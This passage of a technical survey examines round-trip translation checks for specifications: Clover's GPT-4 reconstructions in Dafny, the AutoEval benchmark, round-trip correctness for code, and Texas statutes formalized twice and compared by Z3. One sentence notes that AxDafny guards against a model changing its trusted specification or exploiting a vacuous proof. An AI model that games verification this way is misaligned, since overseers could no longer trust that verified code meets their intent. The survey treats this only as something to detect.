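The parser also has no definitions for most of the words. It treats "handles" as the name of a relation between servers and requests, and would process an invented verb the same way once someone added it to the dictionary. The paraphrase can show that the parser attached a phrase to the wrong word, but not that the author and the programmer disagree about what counts as handling a request.

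In *The Understandability of OWL Statements in Controlled English* (2013), Tobias Kuhn asked people whether statements were true of small diagrams, and they did better with Attempto's English than with a simplified formal notation. This supports the claim that people can understand such sentences, but Kuhn didn't measure how often specification authors notice that a paraphrase differs from what they meant.

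Parsing the generated English with the grammar that produced it can't replace a human check. A correct parser would always return the original tree among its results, so every specification would pass, right or wrong. Parsing could detect ambiguous output, because an ambiguous sentence would produce more than one tree. The 2002 version of the Chalmers tool couldn't do even this, because its rule for treating a value of one type as a value of a more general type adds no words, which made the parser loop.

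A grammar is more useful as a check when it reads the requirement itself, as in FOL-Proof, the 2026 system by Clark and Katz. If a language model wrote the formula, the model then can't influence both sides of the comparison. Coverage is limited, as it was for the Chalmers group, because the rules can check only sentences that the grammar can parse.

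## Clover: checking docstring, specification and code against one another

A hand-written grammar can translate only what its rules cover. In 2023, Sun and colleagues used GPT-4 as the translator instead, so their system, Clover, could work with ordinary docstrings. Clover's premise is that a docstring, a specification and a program for the same task should describe the same behaviour, so a good translator should be able to rebuild any of them from any other.

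### Six checks on three texts

Of Clover's six checks, one is a Dafny proof and the other five are reconstructions, in which GPT-4 rewrites one text from another:

| Check | What GPT-4 writes | Comparison with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Code meets specification | nothing | none; Dafny proves it directly |
| Specification → code | a new program | outputs on five inputs |
| Docstring → code | a new program | outputs on five inputs |
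| Docstring → specification | a new specification | Dafny proof of equivalence |
| Specification → docstring | a new docstring | GPT-4's judgement |
| Code → docstring | a new docstring | GPT-4's judgement |

The comparison of specifications is the strictest. Let P and Q be the original precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ the ones GPT-4 wrote. Dafny has to prove two statements:

P ⟺ P′

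(P ∧ P′) ⟹ (Q ⟺ Q′)

Specifications that differ can't pass, but equivalent ones sometimes fail. For `only_once`, a program that reports whether a value occurs exactly once in an array, GPT-4 worded the specification differently from the original, and Dafny couldn't prove the two equivalent.

Clover compares docstrings by prompting GPT-4 to answer "yes" or "no" on whether they describe exactly the same behaviour. This is a separate call that doesn't include the conversation that produced the new docstring.

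GPT-4 has up to three tries to fix compilation errors when it writes code or a specification. When it writes docstrings, it produces three, and only one has to match.

Each of the three texts must also determine a single result for every input. This rules out tasks with several acceptable answers, such as finding the position of any copy of a number in a list.

### Finding a maximum

The paper's running example is `maxArray`, which has the same specification as `Largest` apart from names and wording. According to its docstring, it returns the maximum value in the array. After Dafny proves that the code meets the specification, the reconstructions begin.

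GPT-4 writes code from the specification using a loop that starts at position 0 instead of 1, which adds one unnecessary comparison but gives the same answers. It also writes a specification from the docstring, with `a.Length > 0` instead of the original's `a.Length >= 1` and `a[k] <= m` instead of `m >= a[k]`. Dafny proves the two specifications equivalent. GPT-4 added the condition that the array must have at least one element, which is missing from both the original docstring and the regenerated one.

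The five test arrays for this program are [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], [−1, −2, −3, −4, −5], [0, 0, 0], [5, 10] and [99]. The first or last element of each is a maximum, so a program that returned the larger of the two would match `maxArray` on all five. Clover compiles the reconstructed program but doesn't verify it, so no other check would expose the difference.

### Faulty versions that Dafny accepts

To test Clover, Sun and colleagues wrote CloverBench, a set of 60 small textbook programs, each with a docstring and a specification. They then made four faulty versions of each, choosing changes that would still pass the Dafny proof:

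| Class | What changed | What stayed correct |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | docstring, made stronger or weaker | specification and code |
| C2 | specification, made weaker | docstring and code |
| C3 | docstring and specification, weakened together | code |
| C6 | specification and code, changed together | docstring |

They skipped C4 and C5, in which the code changes but the specification doesn't, because Dafny would reject those versions.

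With one attempt at each check, Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs. With ten attempts, where a check passes if any attempt succeeds, it accepted 52. It accepted none of the 240 faulty versions in either case.

The sample is small, though, so even with no acceptances among 60 versions, the true acceptance rate for a class could be about 5%. If only a tenth of the programs submitted to Clover were correct, and it accepted 87% of the correct ones and 5% of the rest, about a third of its acceptances would be wrong.

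### Which checks caught the faults

These are the numbers of rejections out of 60, first with one attempt and then with ten:

| Check | Correct | C1 | C2 | C3 | C6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code meets specification | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Specification → code | 7 / 3 | 7 / 3 | 26 / 16 | 26 / 21 | 33 / 27 |
| Docstring → code | 11 / 4 | 39 / 37 | 11 / 4 | 31 / 18 | 58 / 55 |
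| Docstring → specification | 9 / 7 | 57 / 54 | 60 / 60 | 44 / 30 | 60 / 60 |
| Specification → docstring | 0 / 0 | 42 / 34 | 24 / 13 | 24 / 4 | 42 / 27 |
| Code → docstring | 2 / 0 | 57 / 54 | 0 / 0 | 51 / 43 | 43 / 40 |

C2 is the common problem of a weak specification paired with a good docstring. Writing a new specification from the docstring caught all 60 cases. In the per-program results with ten attempts, 35 of them were caught only by this check.

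Translating the specification into a docstring is the simplest form of back-translation, and it did much worse. With one attempt, it accepted all the correct specifications but also 36 of the 60 weak ones. At those rates, if half of all specifications were faithful, only five in eight of the accepted ones would be faithful. With ten attempts, it accepted 47 of the weak ones.

(The paper prints "60%" beside 24 out of 60 for this check in C2 and C3. The results for individual programs show 24 rejections in each class, so the rejection rate was 40%, and 60% was the acceptance rate. An appendix table repeats the slip by giving the acceptance rate for C2 as 0.4.)

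Sun and colleagues blame the comparison of docstrings, in which GPT-4 noticed direct contradictions but often missed information that only one docstring contained. A weakened specification usually leads to this kind of difference.

Another problem with writing code from a weak specification is that GPT-4 often writes the intended program because it recognises the task, even though the specification allows many others. Sun and colleagues saw it write correct code from incomplete specifications and docstrings, so they use neutral method names.

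The strict specification comparison can also reject correct programs. With ten attempts, the check that writes a specification from the docstring rejected seven correct programs, more than any other check. Most of the failures came from GPT-4's poor Dafny. For example, it almost always omitted a required clause about which memory a method reads until the compiler reported the omission.

### When two texts share a gap

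C3 is the class closest to a shared error. The docstring and the specification have the same gap, so accurate translation between them can't reveal it. (When Amster and colleagues reused CloverBench, they left this class out.)

In a C3 version of `maxArray`, for example, the docstring and specification might both require a result at least as large as every element without requiring it to be one of the elements. The two checks between them should then pass. The other reconstructions could reveal the omission, because the code still returns the true maximum. GPT-4 might write a program that returns a larger number, or describe the original code as returning the maximum, which is more than the docstring requires.

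The results for the actual C3 version of `maxArray` followed this pattern. With ten attempts, the two checks between docstring and specification passed, and the three reconstructions that involved the code failed.

In the class as a whole, however, writing a specification from the docstring caught 30 of the 60 versions with ten attempts, even though the docstring and specification were supposed to agree. In some cases, GPT-4 probably wrote invalid Dafny or Dafny failed to find a proof. GPT-4 may also have mistaken the weakened docstring for the usual task and written the full specification, which would differ from the weakened one.

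The results for individual programs show how much Clover relied on this. With ten attempts, 28 of the 60 versions failed only one check. Sixteen failed the check that describes the code, ten failed the one that writes a specification from the docstring, and two failed the one that writes code from the specification. The ten are worrying because Clover would have accepted them, a sixth of the class, if GPT-4 had translated their docstrings accurately and nothing else had changed. For three of the ten, the same check also rejected the correct version, so its rejection of the faulty one isn't evidence that it found the fault.

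Each of these two checks seems to have caught versions that the other missed. The check that describes the code missed 16 versions, and the check that writes a specification from the docstring caught 13 of those, but only 17 of the other 44. (These counts come from the results for individual programs, which show 44 rejections for the first check, while the summary shows 43.) GPT-4 may overlook a subtle gap in a docstring in a comparison but not reproduce it in a new specification, so only the second check catches it. When the gap is obvious, GPT-4 may reproduce it in the specification but notice that the code does more than the docstring says, so only the first check catches it.

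This protection would weaken if GPT-4 became better at literal translation without getting better at comparing docstrings. It also works only if the code is correct.

Sun and colleagues left out C7, the class in which all three texts change. If the changes don't match, the fault should be easier to detect than in the other classes. If they match, the texts describe a different program, and Clover has nothing to detect. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that if all three texts miss the same edge case, "the error cannot be detected."

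Sun and colleagues argue that this should be rare, because language models learn from human writing and so tend to share people's understanding, and they hadn't seen it happen in their experiments. But their benchmark excludes such cases, and learning from human writing doesn't necessarily help, because people also forget edge cases. Dai and colleagues later found that models repeat mistakes across samples, which is another reason to doubt this defence.

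### What the theorem assumes

The paper also gives a mathematical model of a single reconstruction, in which GPT-4 generates a new text from a text x and Clover compares it with an existing text y. GPT-4 could generate many different texts, so the paper groups them by meaning. The group with the highest total probability is GPT-4's preferred meaning for x. The check samples one text from GPT-4 and accepts if it means the same as y.

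The first assumption, "consistency alignment", is that GPT-4 usually prefers the right meaning. The probability that y has the preferred meaning is c₁, which is close to 1, if x and y are consistent, and c₀, which is close to 0, if they are inconsistent.

The second, "concentration", is that GPT-4 writes its preferred meaning much more often than any other. When y is consistent with x and has the preferred meaning, GPT-4 writes that meaning with probability at least l, which might be 30%. When y is inconsistent with x and has some other meaning, GPT-4 writes any given meaning other than its preferred one with probability at most u, which is tiny. Each of these bounds holds with probability at least p, which is close to 1.

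Theorem 3 then gives two bounds:

chance of accepting a consistent pair ≥ l · p · c₁

chance of accepting an inconsistent pair ≤ u · p · (1 − c₀) + (1 − p)(1 − c₀) + c₀

The second formula adds up three ways to accept a bad pair. GPT-4 may happen to write a wrong meaning that it doesn't prefer, the bound on such accidents may fail, or GPT-4 may prefer a wrong meaning.

Suppose c₁ and p are 0.95, l is 0.3, u is 0.01 and c₀ is 0.02. Then the check accepts at least 27% of consistent pairs and at most 8% of inconsistent ones. In ten attempts, a meaning that GPT-4 writes 30% of the time has a 0.97 probability of appearing at least once, while one it writes 1% of the time has a probability of about 0.10. Repetition therefore helps separate consistent pairs from inconsistent ones if u is small enough.

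Suppose GPT-4 tends to make the same mistake as whoever wrote y, so that c₀ is 0.3. The upper limit on the rate of bad acceptances in one attempt then rises to 34%, which is more than the guaranteed minimum rate of good ones. Repeating the attempt doesn't help, because GPT-4 is biased toward the wrong meaning each time. The theorem assumes that shared errors are rare and shows that reconstruction works if they are.

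The model also assumes that each text is consistent with only one meaning of the other. This assumption excludes requirements with two legitimate readings, like the one about requests and servers.

Sun and colleagues don't extend the theorem to all six checks, because the checks aren't independent. With one attempt, the checks accepted 100%, 88%, 85%, 100%, 97% and 82% of correct programs. If they were independent, Clover would have accepted about 59% of these programs, but it accepted 75%. Easy programs tended to pass every check, while hard ones often failed several. Multiplying the rates at which the checks miss faults would be an equally unreliable way to estimate how often Clover misses them.

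### Mistakes that nobody planted

Sun and colleagues chose the faults in CloverBench, so GPT-4 had no particular reason to repeat them. This matters most in C6, where the specification and code agree with each other but not with the docstring. A model that misread a docstring could easily write a specification and code that share the same mistake, and might misread the docstring the same way during the check.

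In a more direct test, GPT-4 wrote a specification and code from each of the 60 docstrings 20 times, and Clover checked the results. GPT-4 produced at least one correct answer for 41 programs, and Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 of those. Of the 1,200 answers, 548 were correct. Clover accepted 490 of these and none of the 652 wrong ones.

This is better evidence than the planted faults, since the same model wrote and checked the answers. But the results don't show how many of the 652 answers had passed the Dafny proof. GPT-4 often wrote invalid Dafny, so many of the answers may never have tested the reconstructions.

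Clover also found mistakes in MBPP-DFY-50, a set of 50 Dafny programs that other researchers had translated by hand from Python. Seventeen were outside Clover's scope, 15 because they needed helper functions and two because their docstrings didn't determine a unique result. Of the other 33, Clover accepted 24 and rejected nine. Sun and colleagues examined all 33 and found that the 24 accepted programs were correct and six of the nine rejected ones were wrong. Clover had accepted 24 of the 27 correct programs, or 89%, with ten attempts. The three it wrongly rejected all failed at the step where Clover writes a specification from the docstring.

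One of the six, `IsSublist`, should report whether one list occurs inside another. This is its postcondition:

```
ensures true <== (exists i :: 0 <= i <= |main| - |sub| &&
                  sub == main[i..i + |sub|])
```

The arrow `<==` means "is implied by". The author presumably meant to write `result` where the line has `true`. As written, the line requires only that true be true if the list occurs, which no program can violate. The code also mistakenly sets the result to false just before it finishes, so it returns false for every input, but Dafny still verifies it.

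Another program tests whether n is a perfect square. Its specification requires that when the answer is false, no square below n equals n. This is always true, so a program that always answered "false" would satisfy the whole specification.

The other four have preconditions that conflict with their docstrings. For example, two docstrings allow empty arrays, but their specifications require at least one element. (The main text lists five such conflicts and one empty postcondition, but the listings show four conflicts and two empty postconditions.) Clover could catch such conflicts because Dafny compares preconditions separately.

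The docstrings in this set are unusually helpful because they list preconditions and postconditions in English. A brief comment such as "checks whether the array is sorted" wouldn't have revealed that the specification wrongly excluded empty arrays.

### After GPT-4

These results are for one model, GPT-4, in 2023. CodeLlama-34b, an open model of the time, got only two of the 60 correct programs through all six checks. GPT-4 did about as well in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, as in Dafny. Clover accepted 32 of 41 correct Verus programs with one attempt and 36 with ten, but Sun and colleagues didn't test faulty versions of them. Models that write better Dafny should get more correct programs accepted, but they might also get more faulty ones accepted, since some of the rejections in C3 seem to have depended on GPT-4's translation errors.

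Later work has mostly addressed separate parts of the problem. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) uses an equivalence proof to judge whether a specification is strong enough, without comparing it with a trusted one. *DafnyCert* (2026) produces machine-checkable certificates of whether a specification allows only one behaviour, which is firmer evidence than GPT-4's success in guessing the program. But a specification that allows only one result may still be wrong, for example if it requires the smallest element when the user wanted the largest.

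Proof failures remain a problem for methods like these. *VeriEquivBench* includes correct specifications by Claude that Dafny couldn't verify as written. *DafnyPro* (2026), which has language models supply the hints Dafny needs, uses the Clover programs as one of its benchmarks. One of its examples is `only_once`, whose working proof includes an extra line that a person would consider too obvious to mention, stating that the whole array equals the slice up to its length.

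*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) addresses the omissions that GPT-4 missed when it compared docstrings. It checks whether each clause of either text has a counterpart in the other, using the relevant code as context, rather than asking a model for one verdict on both texts. It also warns that a successful round trip is not always a reliable sign that the first translation was correct.

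Sun and colleagues considered adding unit tests, but worried that tests could be hard to explain and gave weaker assurance than specifications. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) uses test cases as its standard of correct behaviour when a model writes Dafny specifications. A test can catch a mistake that every translator makes, unless whoever wrote the expected answer made it too.

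*AxDafny* (2026), a system for writing verified programs, treats the specification as trusted and checks that the model hasn't changed it or exploited a vacuous proof. Its evaluation also compiles the verified programs to Python and runs them against separate tests, which could expose a program that meets a weak specification but gives wrong answers.

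## AutoEval: sending formulas through English and testing equivalence with a prover

Clover's results depend both on how well GPT-4 translates and on how well the checks find faults. *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoEval, a benchmark that measures the translation alone. A program generates a random formula, and a language model translates it into English. The same model then translates the English back into a formula without access to the original, and a theorem prover decides whether the two formulas are equivalent. The paper, which also spells the benchmark's name ∀uto∃∨∧L, was published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

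### Rain today, sun yesterday

In the paper's main example, the program generates this formula, where ∧ means "and":

p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ p₁

It also gives the symbols meanings, here "it is raining today" for p₁ and "it was sunny yesterday" for p₂. The model might then write "The weather status was sunny yesterday whilst it is raining today", which drops the repeated p₁ and changes the order.

AutoEval now clears the model's context and gives it only the sentence and the meanings of the symbols. The model returns p₁ ∧ p₂. This formula and the original are true exactly when p₁ and p₂ are both true, so the prover finds them equivalent and the model passes, although it would have failed a symbol-by-symbol comparison.

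Clearing the context stops the model from copying the original formula. The prompt also forbids formulas in the English, and scripts check for them. But the prompt asks for a description from which somebody could reconstruct the formula, not one that a customer could read, so a model can score well by putting the formula into words symbol by symbol. Some runs include worked examples in the prompt, and one of these contains the phrase "the negation of a proposition labeled p2".

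### Generating harder formulas

AutoEval covers three formal languages. Propositional logic combines whole statements with "and", "or" and "not". First-order logic adds objects, relations and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". Regular expressions are patterns for strings. For example, 1\*0 matches zero or more 1s followed by a 0. To compare two regular expressions, AutoEval converts each into the smallest automaton that accepts the same strings. The expressions are equivalent if these automata are identical apart from the names of their states.

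The formulas come from grammars, which are sets of replacement rules. In propositional logic, the symbol S can become (S ∧ S), (S ∨ S), (¬S) or a single proposition, where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Applying the rules repeatedly might produce ¬p₁₀ ∧ (¬p₉ ∨ p₇), which has four operators. Karia and colleagues sampled 500 formulas at each level of difficulty, up to 40 operators for propositional logic and 37 for first-order logic. For regular expressions, they measured difficulty by the depth of the tree of replacements. The full set has about 85,000 examples. Anyone can generate more, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them.

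AutoEval's formulas are randomly generated, which makes them strange as specifications. The first-order grammar has no symbol for "implies" and puts every quantifier at the front. Some quantifiers do nothing, as in ∃x₁. ¬pred2(p4), where x₁ doesn't appear after the quantifier. AutoEval therefore tests brackets and negation thoroughly, but it is a poor test for the index ranges and missing clauses that cause trouble in program specifications.

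### What the models of 2024 could carry across

Karia and colleagues tested 17 models. These are some of their scores, as the share of formulas that came back equivalent:

| Model | First-order, up to 6 operators | First-order, up to 30 operators | Propositional, up to 30 operators | Regular expressions, depth up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
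| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

With one exception, no model exceeded 50% in either logic on formulas with more than 20 operators. GPT-4o was nearly perfect, even with dozens of operators, on propositional formulas made up of three-part "or" clauses joined by "and". Karia and colleagues had tuned their prompts on these formulas, which may explain part of the difference. Nesting probably explains the rest. A flat list of clauses is easy to put into English, but nested formulas are harder because English has no brackets to show where a "not" or an "or" ends.

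Three of the failures that the paper lists show how differently a trip can go wrong (the English is shortened here):

| Original | English | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| ¬p₁₁ ∧ ¬p₈ | It is not the case that both p₁₁ and p₈ are true | ¬(p₁₁ ∧ p₈) |
| ¬p₃ ∧ ¬p₇ | p₃ is not true and p₇ is also not true | ¬p₃ ∨ ¬p₇ |
| ¬p₁₀ ∧ (¬p₉ ∨ p₇) | It is not the case that p₁₀ is true and either p₉ is false or p₇ is true | ¬(p₁₀ ∧ (¬p₉ ∨ p₇)) |

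In all three rows, the prover reports that the formulas are not equivalent, but the cause is different each time. In the first row, the English is wrong and the model translated it back accurately. In the second, the English is right but the translation back into a formula is wrong. In the third, the English is ambiguous because "it is not the case that" can apply to p₁₀ alone or to everything after it.

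These scores are now out of date. Karia and colleagues also tested two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, on about 400 formulas. According to their conference slides, neither model exceeded 50% on formulas with 25 or more operators, though the individual scores are rough because each level had only ten formulas. In slides for a 2025 workshop, they add GPT-5 and conclude that newer models are improving but still have "significant room for improvement".

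Related tests suggest that complexity still matters. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) starts from 897 generated temporal logic formulas and tests only the step from English to logic. Without worked examples, the models' success rate fell as the formulas grew and as the English got longer. *ITPEval* (2026) covers a longer loop, from an English theorem statement to a prover's language, back to English, and into the prover's language again. Across five models combined, about a third of the outputs in two of the provers passed verification at both formal steps, compared with about 11% for Lean 4. This test is much weaker than AutoEval's because it doesn't establish that the two formal statements mean the same thing.

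### Replacing the prover with a model

Equivalence in first-order logic is undecidable, so no program can settle every case, but the provers ran out of time on only 0.66% of the results. Karia and colleagues also tried using language models instead of provers. They showed each model an original formula with the one GPT-4o returned, and asked whether the two were equivalent.

The models did well only on very small formulas, and they tended to answer "yes". ChatGPT, for instance, accepted 100\* and 1(0\*) as equivalent, although only the second matches a 1 with no 0 after it. In another case it treated a double negation as a single one, even though the prompt included an instruction to explain its reasoning before answering.

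A judge's high score can also be misleading. The models seemed almost perfect as judges on the flat "or" clauses, but GPT-4o had translated nearly all of those formulas to English and back correctly, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have seemed almost perfect too. In a round trip, a bias toward "yes" turns failed translations into passes. Clover's GPT-4 judge had a similar weakness with docstrings, where no prover was available. When both texts are formulas, there is little reason to use a model instead of a prover.

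### When two mistakes cancel out

A prover can compare the formulas correctly and still pass a trip whose English was wrong. Karia and colleagues estimate how often this happens using three probabilities:

- pI is the chance that the model describes the formula accurately.
- pA is the chance that it formalizes the English accurately.
- pH is the chance that, after a mistake in each direction, the returned formula is still equivalent to the original.

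The chance of a false pass is then

(1 − pI)(1 − pA)pH

If pI and pA are both 0.9 and pH is 0.1, this comes to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one round trip in a thousand. The reasoning is that wrong English describes a different formula. If that English is translated back accurately, the prover will find that the result is not equivalent to the original. The error goes undetected only if a second mistake, made in translating back, undoes the first.

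This is right as long as the English has one meaning, but the numbers depend on the assumption that the second mistake has little to do with the first. GPT-4o often described the star in a regular expression as "one or more", when it means "zero or more". In one of the paper's examples of this error, the original was 1\*0, the English described one or more 1s followed by a 0, and the returned expression was (1\*)10. The string "0" matches only the original, so the check caught the error.

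It did so because the model misused the phrase only when translating into English. If the model had also turned "one or more" back into a star, it would have returned 1\*0 and passed. A model that makes the mistake in both directions will almost always cancel its first error with its second. If all its errors were like this, the false-pass rate would rise from 0.1% to nearly 1 − pI, which is 10%. The formula still holds if pA and pH refer only to the cases where the English is wrong, but then their values can't be worked out from a model's average accuracy. Clover's theorem has the same weakness.

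### When the English has two readings

Ambiguous English is a bigger problem for the bound, because a misleading sentence can pass without any of the mistakes included in the bound. The sentence about p₁₀, for example, fits both the original formula and the returned one. When p₁₀ and p₇ are false and p₉ is true, the original is false and the returned formula is true. The model failed the test because it chose the other reading when translating the sentence back into logic. If it had chosen the original reading, AutoEval would have recorded a success, even though a person could still have read the sentence as the wrong formula.

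Whether this counts as a false pass depends on what "accurate" means. If an accurate sentence only has to allow the right reading, the English was accurate, so this isn't a false pass and the bound holds. But someone using back-translation to check a specification needs a sentence that leads the reader to the right formula, and by that standard the bound fails.

Suppose the model writes ambiguous English for a share q of the formulas, and picks the original reading with probability s when it translates the English back. That adds roughly qs to the rate of misleading passes. With q at 0.2 and s at 0.9, it adds 18 percentage points to a rate that was supposed to be 0.1%. These values are invented, but the bound doesn't limit either of them.

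A model may also favour the same readings after AutoEval clears its context. One that leans towards "for all … there exists", as most of those Fang and colleagues tested did, would pass the test with the several-servers formula and fail it with the one-server formula, even if it described both with the same ambiguous sentence.

Karia and colleagues suggest translating the returned formula into English and back again, and they raise the bound to the power n for n trips. For two trips, the earlier numbers give a one-in-a-million chance that both are false passes. But a run can also pass if the first English sentence is wrong, a second mistake cancels the error, and the next trip goes well. If the trips are independent, a run with a wrong first sentence still passes both trips about 0.08% of the time, hardly less than the 0.1% for a single trip. If the mistakes are systematic, later trips will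 probably repeat them.

The AutoEval paper also cites its benchmark's agreement with other benchmarks as evidence that false passes are rare. Agreement can't show that, because the models' ranking would be the same if false passes added ten points to every model's score. A better test would be to have people read the English from successful round trips and write down the formulas they understood from it.

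### Good at its own English

AutoEval's agreement with other benchmarks does support its main purpose, comparing models without human labels. Karia and colleagues define its "predictive power" over another benchmark as the probability that a model scoring at least as high as another on AutoEval also scores at least as high on that benchmark. One comparison uses FOLIO, a set of reasoning problems in which experts paired English sentences with first-order formulas. The published scores cover 16 models, which form 120 pairs. In 106 of those pairs, the model with the higher AutoEval score did at least as well at formalizing FOLIO's sentences.

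The models' ranking carries over to human-written English much better than their scores do. GPT-4o recovered 79% of the generated formulas with up to six operators, but its formalizations matched the experts' for only 41% of FOLIO's sentences, most of which are about as simple. GPT-3.5-turbo went from 36% to 33%. GPT-4o's lead therefore shrank from 43 points when each model formalized its own English to eight when both formalized English written by people. Some of GPT-4o's mismatches may be legitimate readings that the experts didn't choose. But a model that describes a formula for its own later use can choose words it will find easy to formalize, which the author of a requirement won't do.

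AutoEval compares each result only with the original formula, which is random and doesn't express anyone's intent, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether a specification is faithful. If a programmer put specifications of similar difficulty through the same loop, about one in five would fail at GPT-4o's 79%, whether or not they were faithful. Checking faithfulness requires a human text in the loop, as in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), where models formalize Texas statutes twice and a solver compares the results.

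### The same trip with code

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) applies the idea to ordinary programs. A model describes a piece of code in at most 128 characters. The researchers replace the code with that description, and the same model writes new code from it. Unit tests are used instead of a prover, so a pass means only that the new code works on the tested inputs.

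AutoEval uses the same model to translate formulas into English and back, because a bad description from one model could make another seem bad at writing formulas. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means that the score can't separate the two skills and that the model translates only its own descriptions.

Code is easier to guess than a random formula. A function called `is_palindrome` hardly needs a description. Allamanis and colleagues therefore repeat the last step with an empty instruction, "TODO: Implement.", and subtract the result:

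lift = success with the description − success without it

On HumanEval, Google's Gemini Nano 2 completed 18.9% of its round trips, a lift of only 3.7 percentage points, because it could write working code about 15% of the time without a description. DeepSeekCoder-33B completed 40.2%, with a lift of 30.4 points. Clover does not include a no-description control.

Round-trip correctness ranked models very well, with a correlation of 0.96 with the standard HumanEval score over seven models. Allamanis and colleagues then ran it on 5,961 pieces of code from 58 open-source projects, without anyone having to write new descriptions or tests, and found that success varied widely between projects.

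An ambiguous English description can pass here too. In one example, the original code reads the oldest item in a full queue without removing it. The model described this as "discard the oldest element", and the new code removed the item. It still passed because the queue drops its oldest item anyway when the next one arrives. Without that rule, the same description would have led to a program that behaves differently.

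The original code also has the same role as the formula in AutoEval. If it contains a bug that its tests miss, a good translator should describe the bug and then reproduce it in the new code. A model that quietly fixed the bug would also pass the tests.

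## Texas statutes formalized twice and compared by a solver

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, starts from a rule in a Texas statute rather than a random formula as in AutoEval. A language model formalizes the rule, translates the formula back into English, and then formalizes that English. The SMT solver Z3 checks whether the two formulas are logically equivalent. If they aren't, another model call looks for the faulty step and the system tries to repair it.

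### Two formulas in one vocabulary

Each of the three translations is a separate model call that shares no context with the others. The call that writes the second formula gets the new English translation, but not the original rule or the first formula.

Z3 returns SAT ("satisfiable") if it finds a situation in which the formulas differ. If no such situation exists, it returns UNSAT, which is the desired result because it means the formulas are equivalent.

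The solver can only compare formulas that use the same vocabulary. If one formula used `on_roadway` and the other `drives_on`, Z3 would treat these as unrelated relations and report a difference. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore put a fixed schema of types and predicates into every prompt. The traffic schema has 626 lines and declares 186 functions and predicates. They sketched it by hand using a pilot set of rules, had a language model propose additions, and revised the result by hand, which they describe as substantial work. Both formulas depend on this schema, so any distinction it cannot express will be missing from both.

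The experiment covered 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules, each tested with both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 never produced a first formula for one wildlife rule, which leaves 453 results. Before repair, the two formulas agreed for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules, depending on the model and the statute.

### A rule that loses its signal

The Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* has a rule for drivers whom somebody else is passing. The driver in front "shall, on audible signal, move or remain to the right". If v is the vehicle in front and w is the one passing it at time t, a faithful formula would be:

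passing(w, v, t) ∧ audible_signal(w, t) → keeps_right(v, t)

(The schema includes `passing` and `audible_signal`; `keeps_right` is a stand-in.) Suppose the model forgets the signal:

passing(w, v, t) → keeps_right(v, t)

This version is too strong. If w passes silently and v stays in the middle of the lane, v breaks the second rule but not the first.

An accurate back-translation is "A vehicle must keep to the right while another vehicle passes it." The next call receives only this sentence, which doesn't mention a signal, so it produces the same formula again and Z3 returns UNSAT. The rule passes, as the order-only sorting formula would, because every later step was accurate. A mistake in the first formula can cause a disagreement only if a later step departs from that formula.

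If the original rule were formalized twice, the second version might at least include the signal. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* describes an Amazon service, Automated Reasoning checks, that makes several redundant formalizations and tests whether they are equivalent. The weakness of this method is that models tend to repeat a mistake across samples, as Dai and colleagues pointed out.

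A real case from the experiment comes from the next subsection of the same statute, which exempts the driver in front from these duties "when passing to the right is permitted". The two formulas agreed, but the English translation between them described a different rule, which required the driver in front to move right and not accelerate whenever the other vehicle was passing on any side but the right.

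The reconstructed rule turns an exemption into an obligation and confuses whether passing on the right is permitted with whether it happens. When a driver is about to turn left from a wide road with two lanes in each direction, others may pass on the right if it is safe, so the exemption applies. If somebody passes on the left anyway, the statute lets the driver in front accelerate, but the reconstruction forbids it. The reconstructed rule also omits the signal, which the version of the rule in the experiment mentioned.

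### Finding the faulty step

When the formulas disagree, a diagnosing model receives the rule, both formulas and the new English. It compares the rule with the first formula, then that formula with the new English, then the English with the second formula, and stops at the first mismatch. It names the faulty step and explains the problem, referring only to the two texts on either side of that step. Another model call uses this explanation to rewrite the step's output, and the system reruns any later steps. This repeats until the formulas agree, for at most three rounds.

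Amrollahi and colleagues compare this with repairing a step chosen at random and with regenerating the translations without a diagnosis. These are the numbers of rules whose formulas agreed at the end:

| Method | Traffic, Claude (of 150) | Traffic, GPT-5.2 (of 150) | Wildlife, Claude (of 77) | Wildlife, GPT-5.2 (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 67 (44.7%) | 92 (61.3%) | 48 (62.3%) | 51 (67.1%) |
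| Random step | 100 (66.7%) | 118 (78.7%) | 60 (77.9%) | 59 (77.6%) |
| Regeneration | 97 (64.7%) | 127 (84.7%) | 63 (81.8%) | 65 (85.5%) |
| Diagnosed step | 128 (85.3%) | 124 (82.7%) | 66 (85.7%) | 60 (78.9%) |
| Diagnosed step, Claude diagnosing | – | 136 (90.7%) | – | 72 (94.7%) |

Diagnosis clearly helped Claude on the traffic rules. In two complete reruns of the experiment, diagnosis averaged 128.5 agreements, against 105 for random repair and 100.5 for regeneration. It did not help GPT-5.2. Diagnosis had led random repair on the traffic rules, but that lead disappeared in the reruns, where the two averaged 124 and 125. On the wildlife rules, both methods averaged 60.5. Regeneration did better than either.

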